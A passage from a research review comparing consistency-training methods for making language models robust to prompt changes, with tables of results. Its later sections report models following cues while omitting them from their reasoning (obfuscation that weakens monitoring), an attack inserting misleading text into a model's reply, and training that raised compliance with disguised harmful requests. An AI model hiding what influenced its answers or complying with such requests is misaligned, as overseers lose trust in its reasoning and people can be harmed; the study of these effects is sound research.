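For CoIN, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the same question under two templates, then subtracted the average similarity between different questions. The result is high if the model groups prompts by question and near zero if it doesn't. They measured this at the last token of the correct answer, which they supplied with the prompt. CoIN applies its loss at that token. They also measured it at the last token of the prompt alone, where a deployed model has to start its own answer.

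At the end of the answer, CoIN's separation was 0.74 to 0.79, and no other method exceeded 0.063. At the end of the prompt, CoIN led the next best method by at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it separated questions less well than ordinary training on varied templates did.

The likely reason is that CoIN's loss applies after the model has read the answer. Matching examples share an answer, and in Sadrieh's setup non-matching examples always have different answers. The model can therefore lower the loss by recording which answer it just read, without learning to recognize the same question in different words.

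Sadrieh tried to fix this by moving the loss to the last token of the prompt on the two small models. Separation at that token rose from 0.21 on one model and 0.08 on the other to 0.61 on both. The average score barely changed on the Llama model and fell by 4.4 points (on a 100-point scale) on the Qwen model, and answers varied between templates as much as before or slightly more. Training methods that gave better separation at the end of the prompt had tended to score higher, but increasing separation directly didn't raise scores. This counts against the idea that pulling hidden states together is enough to make a model answer based on a prompt's meaning.

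For PPCL, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the divergence between templates on the validation set, which reuses the training tasks and templates, and on the test set, which doesn't. The table shows how much each method changed the divergence at the first token of the answer, compared with single-template training.

| Model | Varied templates, validation | PPCL, validation | Varied templates, test | PPCL, test |
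|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −77% | −72% | −17% | +6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −76% | −78% | +16% | +25% |
| Qwen3 8B | −57% | −62% | −22% | −23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −78% | −82% | −32% | −27% |

(The varied-template columns are for all versions in one batch.)

On the validation set, varied templates alone removed most of the divergence, and PPCL removed slightly more on three of the four models. On the test set, PPCL was ahead on only one model, by one point. Most of the consistency from varied templates didn't carry over to the test set either. On the small Llama model, both methods left the outputs less consistent on new tasks than training on one template did. Both methods taught the models consistency that was largely specific to the training tasks and templates, so the table doesn't show that consistency learned from varied data carries over better than consistency learned from the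 loss.

Sadrieh and Štefánik's conclusion that the losses work in the training setting but don't generalize holds only for the quantities the losses target. The answers were no better even in the training setting. On the validation set in Sadrieh's thesis, CoIN scored 3 to 6 points below shuffled templates on every model. PPCL scored 2 to 7 points below on three models and tied on the large Llama model. A transfer ratio for the losses would have a denominator of zero or less in most cases, so we would need a setup in which the losses improve the answers before asking whether that benefit transfers.

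### Conflicting updates

Sadrieh and Štefánik also suggest why batching might matter. Each example in a batch produces a gradient, which is a proposed change to each of the model's parameters, and the optimizer uses the average of these gradients at each training step. When a batch contains several templates, the gradients from different templates can partly cancel.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Training on examples in one template would raise the first by 3 and the second by 2, while training on the same examples in another template would raise the first by 3 and lower the second by 2. The average of these two updates raises the first by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Each update has a length of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, and their average has a length of 3, so averaging makes the update about 17 percent shorter.

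In the two Llama models, at least two templates pushed 57 to 64 percent of the parameters in opposite directions, and averaging these pushes discarded 18 to 20 percent of their length. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which fits the idea that it comes from the prompt's surface wording.

These percentages make the disagreement between templates look larger than it is. If five templates pushed each parameter up or down at random, at least two would push in opposite directions on 94 percent of the parameters. The parameter changes from different templates also pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so most of the change was shared across templates.

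With one template per batch, the opposing changes still happen in successive steps, although the researchers argue that this method avoids the conflict. In the example, the second parameter would rise by 2 in one step and fall by 2 in the next, ending where it started. The optimizer they used adjusts its step sizes as it goes, so the order could still matter, but the paper's scores show little difference that the conflict could explain. Averaged over the four models, one template per batch scored 0.599, and all versions in one batch scored 0.596. Their worst-template scores were 0.442 and 0.441.

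Sadrieh tested the explanation more directly with Prompt-TIES, a method that changes how the optimizer combines the suggestions. It drops the smallest fifth of each template's suggestions. For each parameter, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the suggestions in that direction. If the suggestions for a parameter from three templates are +2, +1 and −2, ordinary averaging gives about 0.3, and Prompt-TIES gives 1.5.

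On the two small models, this roughly halved how much the score on a question varied between templates, compared with ordinary averaging of the same batches. It did so on both the validation set and the test set, which had new tasks and templates. This is the best example in these experiments of consistency that carries over, although the method adds no consistency loss. Average scores fell slightly, so the models became more consistent without becoming more accurate. In one COPA example about what follows when a couple gets engaged, the small Llama model trained this way gave the same wrong answer under all seven templates, that they take some time apart.

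The benefit was also smaller when the researchers picked the most likely option instead of reading the generated answer. Variation between templates then fell by only 11 percent on the small Llama model and 2 percent on the small Qwen model. The large models showed no consistent benefit, possibly because LoRA's updates are harder to combine parameter by parameter.

### What the comparison leaves open

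The study is good evidence that a developer with many templates shouldn't expect PPCL or CoIN to add much. It is weaker evidence about whether consistency losses can make a model robust to prompt changes in general, partly because the test changed tasks and templates together. The study didn't test new templates on the training tasks, which would have separated the two effects.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also did limited tuning of the losses. They chose a learning rate for each loss on each model, but tuned PPCL's weight only on the small models. For CoIN, they kept the settings its inventors chose for a much older model. They point out that both losses clearly changed the quantities they were designed to change, so poor tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A different weight could still have balanced consistency and accuracy better. They also tested only one method of each type, and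 left out methods that need no correct answers, such as Flip-Flop Consistency.

Most importantly, the study didn't test any one kind of prompt change separately. All the variation came from templates, which mix changes in wording, layout and option order, and Sadrieh lists the absence of typos as a limitation. The results don't contradict CoIN's original gains on misspelled instructions, because the study didn't test the retrained models on misspelled prompts.

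### Perturbing hidden states instead of text

PPCL and CoIN can compare only the prompts that a trainer supplies. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, tried to avoid this limit by adding vectors to the model's hidden states during training instead of rewriting prompts. An added vector isn't tied to any kind of text change, so in principle this training could prepare a model for changes that the trainer didn't anticipate.

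They first looked at Llama 2 13B on RobustAlpaca, a benchmark of 100 user requests with ten paraphrases each. The paraphrase that led to the worst response tended to produce a hidden state unusually far from that of the original request. The correlation between this distance and the loss of quality was 0.36, so distance predicts the loss only weakly.

Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, alternates between two steps. The first freezes the model and searches for a vector δ to add to the hidden states at one layer:

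make ‖δ‖ as large as possible, subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the vector, and J is the model's loss on the desired response, computed with and without δ. The limit ε is a proxy for preserving the meaning, on the assumption that a true paraphrase shouldn't make the right response much less likely. To enforce the limit, the algorithm adds a penalty whose weight rises whenever the change in loss exceeds ε. The second step freezes δ and trains the model to give the desired response despite it. The trainer mixes this with ordinary fine-tuning.

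Training most needs to fix the paraphrases that make the model respond badly, but this design's limit rules out any δ that raises the loss by more than ε. The search therefore finds large disturbances that the model already tolerates fairly well. Standard latent adversarial training instead looks for the most harmful δ below a fixed length, with nothing to keep it close to the original meaning.

Fu and Barez used GPT-4o-mini to judge how often each model's responses beat GPT-4's. The table gives, in percent, each model's average win rate over paraphrases and its win rate on the worst paraphrase of each request.

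| Training | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, worst | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4 | 1.4 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| Added paraphrases | 13.8 | 1.8 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| Consistency training on the same paraphrases | 11.6 | 3.1 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 15.0 | 2.0 | 12.1 | 1.4 |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 15.5 | 2.0 | 14.1 | 1.6 |

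The second and third rows also compare varied data with consistency training, since both used the same 10,000 paraphrases. Consistency training lowered the average on both models. It improved the worst case on Llama but made it worse on Mistral.

Latent adversarial paraphrasing had the best average on both models, but its worst-case gains over ordinary fine-tuning were only 0.6 and 1.6 points. In a separate table of variations on the method, the same Llama model scored 5.0 in the worst case and 17.9 on average. The two results for the same method differ by more than its measured benefit on that model, and the difference is unexplained. A third model, Llama 2 13B, gained 4 points in the worst case, but that test used only 40 requests.

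This method used no reworded text in training, so paraphrases were in a sense a kind of change the model hadn't seen. But Fu and Barez designed the method around paraphrases, and their starting observation came from the same 100 requests they later used as the test. They didn't test typos, templates or option order. Success on those would have been much better evidence that disturbing hidden states protects against changes the method wasn't designed for.

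### Limiting how far the model moves

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, combine a consistency loss with a theoretical argument for why robustness might extend to new perturbations. Their method, S²R², is for long answers such as summaries. A summary of a perturbed article may match the original summary almost everywhere and still get one crucial number wrong. That error would barely change a loss averaged over the whole text.

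S²R² splits the output into segments at punctuation marks and compares their hidden states under the clean and perturbed prompts. An algorithm matches each segment to its closest counterparts and measures its drift, d, as the remaining difference. The loss for U segments is

(1/U) Σ d + (1/β) log Σ exp(β d)

The first term is the average drift, and the second is close to the largest drift when β is large. If three segments have drifts of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50, the average is 0.20, but with β at 10 the second term is 0.50. Training therefore concentrates on the segment that changed most.

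The theoretical argument concerns a further term that limits the size of the LoRA update. With LoRA's two small matrices, A and B, a pretrained weight matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + BAᵀ. A PAC-Bayesian bound limits a model's expected error on new data to its error on the training data plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the distance between P, a probability distribution over models chosen before training, and Q, the distribution after training. If P is centered on the pretrained model and both distributions are bell-shaped with similar widths, this distance is roughly

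KL(Q ‖ P) ≈ (1/2τ²) Σ (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

where τ is the width of P. A smaller update gives a smaller penalty. S²R² limits the product ‖A‖ ‖B‖ instead of the sum of squares, which Li and colleagues justify with the identity

‖A‖² + ‖B‖² = (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² + 2 ‖A‖ ‖B‖

Limiting the product of the two norms also limits the sum of their squares when the norms are equal, but not when they drift apart. For example, norms of 3 and 3 have a product of 9 and a sum of squares of 18, while norms of 6 and 1 have a smaller product, 6, but a larger sum, 37. In the models the researchers checked, the norms of A totaled 2 to 2.7 times those of B. At those ratios, twice the product is about 65 to 80 percent of the sum of squares.

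The larger problem is that standard PAC-Bayesian bounds assume new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. For a model trained on typos and synonyms, the bound would cover further typos and synonyms but not reordered options, which come from a different distribution. Li and colleagues present the argument as an interpretation, not a guarantee. They suggest that a model that stays close to its pretrained state is less likely to overfit to particular perturbations. That is reasonable, but the pretrained model is itself sensitive to prompt changes, so staying close to it could preserve that sensitivity.

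The experiments don't test the suggestion about new perturbations either. Li and colleagues train and test on the same kinds of changes (typos, deleted words, synonyms and paraphrases), and they don't report a run that leaves one of them out of training. They do test transfer to new datasets. They trained BART, a small summarization model, on news articles and tested it on biomedical papers, using a combined error score that mostly measures how much the summary's meaning changes when the article is perturbed. S²R² scored 0.19, against 0.33 for SMART, an older consistency method. On news articles, SMART did slightly better, scoring 0.18 against 0.20 for S²R².

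So S²R² stayed consistent on a new kind of article much better than SMART did, under kinds of perturbation it had already seen. This result is more encouraging for consistency losses than PPCL's, though the score depends more on whether summaries are stable than on whether they are good. The advantage may have come from the limit on the LoRA update, as the theory suggests, or from the segment loss alone. Li and colleagues leave testing each term separately to future work.

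## Whether different perturbations disturb the same parts of a model

Typos and unfamiliar templates are different changes to a prompt, but they might disrupt the same parts of a model. For example, both could weaken the attention heads that carry information from the question to the answer. Training that made those heads robust to typos would then help with templates too. Alternatively, typos could disrupt the part of the model that assembles tokens into words, while templates disrupt the part that works out which text is the question. In that case, training that fixed one problem would not fix the other.

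Training a model to ignore one kind of prompt change is most likely to make it robust to others if very different kinds, such as typos and template changes, disturb the same components in similar ways. If each kind disturbs different components, we should expect the model to learn robustness to each separately. The clearest evidence for a shared component would be that repairing it undoes the damage from both typos and template changes. Finding that the repair helps with only one of them would count against it.

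Nearly all the evidence comes from models not trained for invariance, so it is only indirectly relevant to transfer. Training can make a model correct for a prompt change far from the layers that the change disrupts. For example, even if typos and template changes both disrupt the later layers, a model might learn to correct typos in its early layers, which might not help with template changes.

### Six perturbations in small models

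In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and ran them through four sizes of GPT-2 (a model from 2019) and two small Qwen2.5 models. They measured output divergence, which is the share of the model's continuation that changes when the passage changes, and negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability.

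Two other measures describe the hidden states. Centered kernel alignment is 1 when the clean and perturbed states of a layer have the same geometry, and falls toward 0 as the geometries become less similar. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the states vary in, based on each state's distances to its two nearest neighbors.

The researchers also scored the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 on four functions. Previous-token heads attend to the token before the current one. Duplicate heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, and induction heads attend to the tokens that followed those copies. Copying heads make the tokens they attend to more likely in the output. The last four columns of the table give the correlation between each score and how much more widely a head spread its attention after the perturbation.

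| Perturbation (30% strength) | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood (clean: 3.9) | Previous-token | Duplicate | Induction | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.2 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.2 | −0.22 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.6 | −0.47 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.4 | −0.36 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
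| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.4 | −0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.0 | −0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

Under all six perturbations, heads with high induction scores tended to spread their attention more, and heads with high previous-token scores tended to spread it less. The first effect makes sense because induction heads depend on repeated text, which every one of these changes can break.

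Other effects were specific to certain perturbations. Duplicate heads reacted strongly to shuffling but not to changed characters. Random characters and typos reduced the intrinsic dimension of the early layers, while random tokens increased dimension the most. Related perturbations seem to have related effects, since the head correlations were almost the same for random characters and typos, and similar for random tokens and random words.

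The sizes of the effects are hard to compare. Changing 30 percent of characters alters about 83 percent of five-letter words, while changing 30 percent of words leaves the other 70 percent intact. Kernel alignment was lowest for random characters and typos, but these perturbations also change the number of tokens in a passage, so the comparison partly pairs tokens that don't correspond.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a component matters. The researchers ran the perturbed passage, replaced one head's output with its output on the clean passage, and measured how much of the rise in negative log-likelihood this reversed. If the negative log-likelihood is 3.9 for the clean passage, 8.6 for the perturbed one and 8.1 after patching, the recovery is 0.5/4.7, or about 11 percent.

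Patching copying heads tended to help most, both for random tokens and for shuffling. Across heads, copying score correlated with recovery of negative log-likelihood at 0.76 for random tokens and 0.64 for shuffling. The correlations stayed positive (0.73 and 0.51) after the researchers accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights.

This is the study's best evidence of a shared site, but Chan and colleagues point out that these heads may have more influence on the output in general. They also don't report whether the same individual heads gave the most recovery in both cases. Patching needs the clean and perturbed passages to have matching tokens, so they couldn't use it for typos or synonyms, and they didn't study templates.

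The pattern held only partly across models. Random tokens changed the output by nearly the same amount in all six models (0.57 to 0.58), and for the other perturbations the two model families' average output divergences differed by at most 0.07. The families differed more internally. Random characters and typos increased early-layer dimension more in Qwen2.5, while random tokens, random words and shuffling had larger effects on dimension in GPT-2. The head scores and patching cover only the smallest GPT-2, so we don't know whether the shared effects on heads hold at larger sizes.

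### Similar failures, different corrections

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They rewrote 500 MMLU questions in six ways, including adding red herrings and recasting sentences in the form "It was ... that". When the models had answered the original question correctly, they got 7 to 8 percent of the rewrites wrong.

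The researchers predicted these failures from three numbers: the margin by which the right answer led on the original question, the distance between the original and rewritten prompts' hidden states at the last token, and how much this distance grew over a few later layers. They fitted the predictor on five kinds of rewrite and tested it on new questions with the sixth.

The predictor ranked a failed rewrite above a successful one 95 percent of the time for Qwen and 91 percent for Gemma, where guessing would give 50. Including the kind of rewrite as a further input didn't help, so failures look much alike whatever kind of rewrite causes them. (The researchers chose which layers to use partly from the same questions, which may flatter these figures.)

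The original margin alone gave 87 and 79 percent. Much of the similarity between the failures is therefore that the model was already close to a wrong answer. This suggests that training that widens the margins of right answers should protect against every family of perturbations, even if they disturb different parts of the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean prompts may also widen these margins, which could partly explain why control runs account for so much apparent transfer.

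Hu and colleagues also compared the directions in which rewrites move the hidden state. For each of 48 rewrites in Gemma, they computed the vector that would move the rewritten prompt's hidden state back to the original's. The average cosine similarity between these corrections was 0.47 for rewrites of the same kind and 0.34 for rewrites of different kinds. Random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions would have an average similarity of about zero, so the corrections for different kinds of rewrite point in partly similar directions.

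It isn't enough for one fixed correction to serve them all. If c is the cosine similarity between the correction a prompt needs and the one applied, the best possible step leaves

√(1 − c²)

of the original distance. With c at 0.34, 94 percent of the distance remains. With c at 0.47, 88 percent remains, so a correction borrowed from the same kind of rewrite would do little better. Whatever repair a model learns probably has to depend on the question as well as the perturbation.

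Another experiment suggests that failures from different kinds of rewrite could still be repaired in one place. The researchers tested three kinds of rewrite on a separate set of reading questions: synonyms and paraphrases, restructured grammar, and irrelevant additions. They restored the output of Qwen's attention layer 54 (of 64) to its value on the original prompt. This fixed 16 of 37 failures, including some from each kind of rewrite. Corrections taken from a different question and a different kind of rewrite, but with the same answer letter, worked in only 10 of 148 attempts.

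The same layer could therefore be used for all three kinds, although each prompt needed its own correction. But layer 54 is late enough in the model that its answer may already be mostly determined there. If so, restoring that layer would help with any perturbation, without showing where the damage began. The borrowed corrections also came from other questions, so their poor results don't show that the kind of rewrite was the problem.

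Whether a rewrite caused a failure also depended on the order of the options. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one of four orders, 28 did so in only one, and none did in all four. A rewording and a reordering can apparently combine to change the model's answer when the choice is close, even if they affect that choice in different ways.

For code, the directions look more distinct. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, renamed variables and added spaces without changing what the programs did. In a middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they subtracted the hidden states before each change from those after it. In a two-dimensional plot, the differences from renaming and spacing formed clearly separate groups, and so did the differences from individual rules within each family. Like CoIN's plots, this one is only suggestive. Each spacing rule also always affects the same few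 symbols, so the groups may partly reflect which symbols changed.

### How easily a model recognizes a perturbation

Another approach looks for a property that makes a perturbation harmful whatever its family. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, proposed that models are most vulnerable to perturbations they can easily learn to recognize. They tested BERT and three other text classifiers, all of which predate today's large language models, on eight perturbations such as keyboard typos, shuffled words and leetspeak ("qui3t").

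To measure how recognizable a perturbation was, they randomly gave each text one of two labels, then perturbed some of the texts that had a particular label. Because the labels were random, a classifier could predict them only by detecting the perturbation. They varied the share of perturbed texts from 0.1 to 100 percent, and counted a perturbation as easier to recognize if the classifier could learn it from fewer examples.

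More recognizable perturbations lowered accuracy more on the real task, with correlations of −0.64 to −0.82 between recognizability and robustness on three datasets. Training directly on a perturbation also helped more when the perturbation was more recognizable, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. For movie reviews, leetspeak was the most recognizable on average, and added or missing spaces were the least.

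One property predicts the harm from eight different perturbations, which hints at a common cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that bringing the hidden states of clean and perturbed texts closer together could help by making perturbations harder to recognize. But a model that easily recognizes leetspeak should also find it easier to learn a fix that works only for leetspeak. The researchers tested each kind of training only on the perturbation it used, so their results give the gain on that perturbation but not on others, and a transfer ratio needs both.

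In larger models, different perturbations may be disruptive partly because they all make the text unfamiliar. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained small classifiers called probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos, punctuation noise and odd word order ("Much to learn, you still have") made true and false statements harder to separate, roughly in proportion to how improbable the altered text was under the model.

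Translation into French or Spanish didn't fit this pattern. It made true and false statements much harder to separate, although the translations were no less probable under the model than the originals. Negating the statements had little effect on either measure. Training a model to handle improbable text might therefore help with both typos and odd word order, but it wouldn't address every perturbation. Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each altered dataset, so their results show that several changes damage the same information, but not whether they damage it in the same place.

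Neurons that respond to one perturbation can also have a broader role. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name a word from its definition and looked for neurons that were more active when the definition contained a typo. To separate the effect of a typo from the effect of the extra tokens it creates, they also compared the typos with correctly spelled words split into the same number of tokens.

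Tsuji and colleagues switched off the 0.5 percent of neurons that responded most to typos in the smallest Gemma 2 model. Accuracy fell from 86 to 73 percent on definitions with typos and from 100 to 84 percent on clean definitions, while switching off random neurons made little difference. The model seems to handle typos partly with neurons it also uses for text without typos, so training that strengthened them could plausibly help with other perturbations, but the study tested only typos. The location of these neurons also varied between models. Many were in the early layers of Gemma 2 and in the late layers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

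### Why closer hidden states don't prove a general solution

When consistency training brings the hidden states of clean and perturbed prompts closer together, it may do so only for the variants used in training. Closer states therefore don't necessarily show that the model has learned to ignore perturbations in general. CoIN's plots are better evidence of a general effect than most, because they show the hidden states of misspelled instructions moving toward those of clean ones after training on paraphrases alone.

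Similarity may also hold at only one token. CoIN separated questions much better at the end of the answer than at the end of the prompt. The state of the prompt's last token also lacks some of the information later layers use, because they draw on the states of other tokens too. When Hu and colleagues swapped only the last token's state between original and rewritten prompts, the resulting difference two layers later deviated from the natural difference by 48 percent on average.

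Training can also reduce the distance between two hidden states without removing the part of the difference that affects the answer. Suppose a perturbation shifts a hidden state by 3 in one direction and by 1 in a perpendicular direction, and only the second shift affects the answer. Training that removes the first shift reduces the distance from about 3.2 to 1, but the answer is as wrong as before.

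The direction of the shift in a model's hidden state can affect whether a rewrite fails. For 44 failed rewrites, Hu and colleagues changed the direction of part of the shift in Qwen's hidden state while keeping the total distance the same. Using the direction from a successful rewrite of the same question fixed 75 percent of the failures, compared with about 39 percent for random directions.

### Measuring similarity and transfer together

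To test the prediction properly, researchers would measure how similarly two families of perturbations disturb a model, train the model on one, and see whether it becomes robust to the other. No published study appears to do this for language models. Yan and colleagues examined hidden states and robustness after training with CoIN, but they didn't measure beforehand how similar the effects of paraphrases and typos were.

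The closest equivalent is for images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on 512 combinations of nine simple changes, such as shifting an image or altering its colors. They tested each classifier on 15 other kinds of damage, such as blur and noise. To measure similarity, they used a separate network of the same design that had not trained on these changes:

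distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

Here f is the average shift that a change causes in the network's hidden states, a ranges over samples of the training changes, and c ranges over samples of the test damage. The formula takes the minimum because one close match in the training mix can be enough for robustness. When the researchers trained a classifier on a mix of noise and blur, its errors on noisy images stayed low until the share of noise in the mix was almost zero.

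Classifiers made fewer errors when the changes they were trained on were closer to the test damage. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 kinds of damage. For example, training on shifted images helped with motion blur, because overlaid shifted copies of an image look much like a blur. Mintun and colleagues then used the same distance measure to build a new test from kinds of damage far from the usual ones. Training methods designed for general robustness did much worse on it, though some still beat ordinary training.

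## Whether the behavior that carries over is the intended one

Suppose a trainer wants a model to stop changing its answers to match remarks like "I'm fairly sure it's B". After consistency training, the model might answer each question on its merits, as the trainer hoped. But it might instead keep following the remarks without mentioning them in its reasoning, or start to ignore anything users tell it about the answer, including valid corrections. Any of these behaviors can lower the training loss and could carry over to cues left out of training. Counting how often a cue changes the answer isn't enough to tell which one the model learned.

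### Matching whole responses and matching rates

BCT trains the model to reproduce its response to the prompt without the cue. That response can't mention the cue, so the training makes any sentence about the cue less likely, even "Someone argues for B, but the argument is wrong". The answer may be a single token after 200 tokens of reasoning, so the model can remove much of the loss by imitating the reasoning in that response while the cue still affects its answer.

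In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues call this obfuscation. It worries them because developers read models' reasoning to catch problems, which works badly if the model leaves out what influenced it. Their alternative, Rate Matching Consistency Training (RMCT), makes only the rate of cue-following consistent. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For each question, the model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. Each response to the prompt with the cue then gets

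reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

Here p is the share of responses that pick the cued option when the cue is present, and p₀ is the share when the cue is absent. T is 1 if this response picks the cued option and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the model picks the cued option 40 percent of the time with the cue and 5 percent without it. A response that picks it gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. Training on these rewards lowers the 40 percent rate. The rewards shrink to zero as the rate approaches 5 percent, and if the rate drops below 5 percent, picking the cued option earns a positive reward. The model therefore gains nothing by learning to avoid whichever option the cue names.

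RMCT gives a response that discusses the cue and rejects it the same +0.14 as one that never mentions it, so it does not directly encourage or discourage disclosure. It can still discourage disclosure indirectly, because if nearly every response that mentions an argument also follows it, penalizing the responses that follow it also penalizes mentioning it.

RMCT could pull the rates for several prompt variants toward their average instead of using a clean prompt as the reference. This would suit templates and paraphrases, where no version is the clean one. Imran and colleagues tested RMCT only on biasing cues.

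### Disclosure of untrained cues

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a single cue, an argument for a wrong answer inserted into the prompt. They used questions about logic and everyday situations for training and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection, for testing. They tested the trained cue and five others: a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact about one option, a wrong answer planted in the model's earlier turn, misleading black squares, and examples with wrong labels.

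Imran and colleagues measured how often adding a cue switched the model's answer to the cued option. They then measured how many of the responses with switched answers mentioned the cue.

| Measure | Llama, BCT | Llama, RMCT | GPT OSS, BCT | GPT OSS, RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the trained cue | Fell most | Fell | Fell most | Fell |
| Following untrained cues (average) | Fell | Fell about as much | No clear change | Fell |
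| Mentioning the trained cue | Fell | No clear fall | Fell | Fell |
| Mentioning untrained cues (average) | Fell | No clear fall | Fell | Rose |

BCT did not improve GPT OSS's average resistance to untrained cues, mainly because the model followed planted earlier answers more often than before. But it did make the model less likely to mention untrained cues that had changed its answer.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain this. In the control run for BCT, which used clean prompts on both sides, the models mentioned cues about as often as before training. Accuracy on clean questions also changed little, with all differences within sampling error. On Llama, it went from 13 percent to 16 with BCT and 18 with RMCT. On GPT OSS, it went from 11 percent to 14 with BCT and 10 with RMCT.

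Chance also distorts the disclosure rate, because the test compares one response with the cue and one without it, and some answers would switch anyway. Suppose a cue changes a model's answer on 30 of 100 questions, the answer switches by chance on another 10, and the model mentions the cue in 20 of the 30 real cases. The disclosure rate is 20/40, or 50 percent. If training halves the number of real cases and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 10/25, or 40 percent, even though the model still mentions the cue in two-thirds of the real cases.

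This can't explain all of the results. On GPT OSS, BCT made the model disclose untrained cues less often but did not clearly make it follow them less often. On Llama, RMCT reduced how often the model followed these cues about as much as BCT did, but did not clearly reduce disclosure.

RMCT doesn't guarantee disclosure, as the result for GPT OSS on the trained cue shows. When the researchers trained on two cues (the argument and the wrongly labeled examples), RMCT also reduced disclosure somewhat, though much less than BCT did.

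RMCT also takes a lot of compute. It clearly reduced cue-following with only 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 examples. But RMCT used 256 responses per question, or 16,384 in total, and each could be up to 20,480 tokens long. That is four times as many responses as the models wrote for BCT's training data.

The size of RMCT's benefit is uncertain. In the original logs for the middle of three learning rates, it cut switches toward the trained cue from 65 percent to about 14. Gupta and colleagues, who compared four consistency methods in 2026, reran this training and got 36 percent in one run and 35 in another. On untrained cues, the rate fell from 42 percent to 38 and 31, compared with 32 in the original logs. They suggest that the gap may come from luck in a run of only 16 updates, or from rounding when they merged the trained weights into the model. (Prakhar Gupta worked on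 both papers, so the re-test isn't fully independent.)

### Consistency at different points in the model

BCT and RMCT both work on what a model writes. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares BCT with three methods that match a model's internal states between clean and altered prompts. The established one, activation consistency training (ACT), matches hidden states. The paper adds two others. AttCT matches how much weight each attention head gives to each earlier token, and MLPCT matches the activity inside the MLPs, small networks in each layer that transform each token's vector separately.

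The internal methods were far better than BCT at making models ignore a user's suggested answer. Averaged over five models, the suggestion's effect on new questions fell to 2 percent of its original size with AttCT, 4 percent with ACT and 19 percent with MLPCT, but only to 78 percent with BCT. However, these tests reused the suggestion wordings from training, and the resistance barely carried over to a separate set of questions about agreeing with users. The rate of agreement there fell only from 90 percent to between 78 and 84 percent, where 50 percent would mean no bias toward the user.

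BCT may have done badly here because of its settings. With the original data and settings, training Llama 3.1 8B with BCT reduced the cue's effect on exam questions only from 20 points to 18. When Gupta and colleagues trained it with BCT on their own data at ten times the learning rate, the effect fell to 9 points. ACT still did better, reducing it to 3 points.

BCT was the best method on other problems. Gautam and colleagues tested an attack that places misleading text in the model's own reply, after the prompt. A token's hidden state depends only on the tokens before it, so the states over the prompt are identical with and without the attack, and the internal methods had no difference to remove. BCT stopped the attack completely. It also nearly eliminated the distressed-sounding replies that Gemma 3 27B writes after users reject its work many times in a row, while all three internal methods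 made this problem slightly worse.

In another test, background details in the prompt led a Gemma model to answer as a historical or fictional character, sometimes with that character's harmful views. After BCT on one character, the model stopped taking on that character and 43 others that the training left out. MLPCT had the same effect, but the model's answers became less safe even for harmless characters, falling from 90 to 60 on a 100-point scale.

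BCT kept that score at 100, which Gautam and colleagues count as preserving good behavior. But the model also stopped taking on harmless characters, which it had done 97 percent of the time before training. It seems to have learned not to take on any character suggested by context. That is the intended behavior if the details are a trick, but it is too broad for users who want role-play.

The researchers also tested on Gemma 3 27B whether training against one problem helped with another. Training with BCT against distressed replies cut a frustration score from 4.50 to 0.54 on a 10-point scale, but it raised compliance with disguised harmful requests from 49 to 87 percent. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping, which is appropriate after a rejection, and that it carried this behavior over to dangerous requests, where it is wrong.

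They also report that BCT against disguised harmful requests cut the effect of suggested answers to 42 percent of its original size. This result is hard to interpret because the same training didn't reduce compliance with the requests themselves (49 percent before, 51 percent after). A transfer ratio would therefore have a negative denominator. There was also no control run, so the gain could come from fine-tuning the model on its own responses.

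### Losing correct cues along with wrong ones

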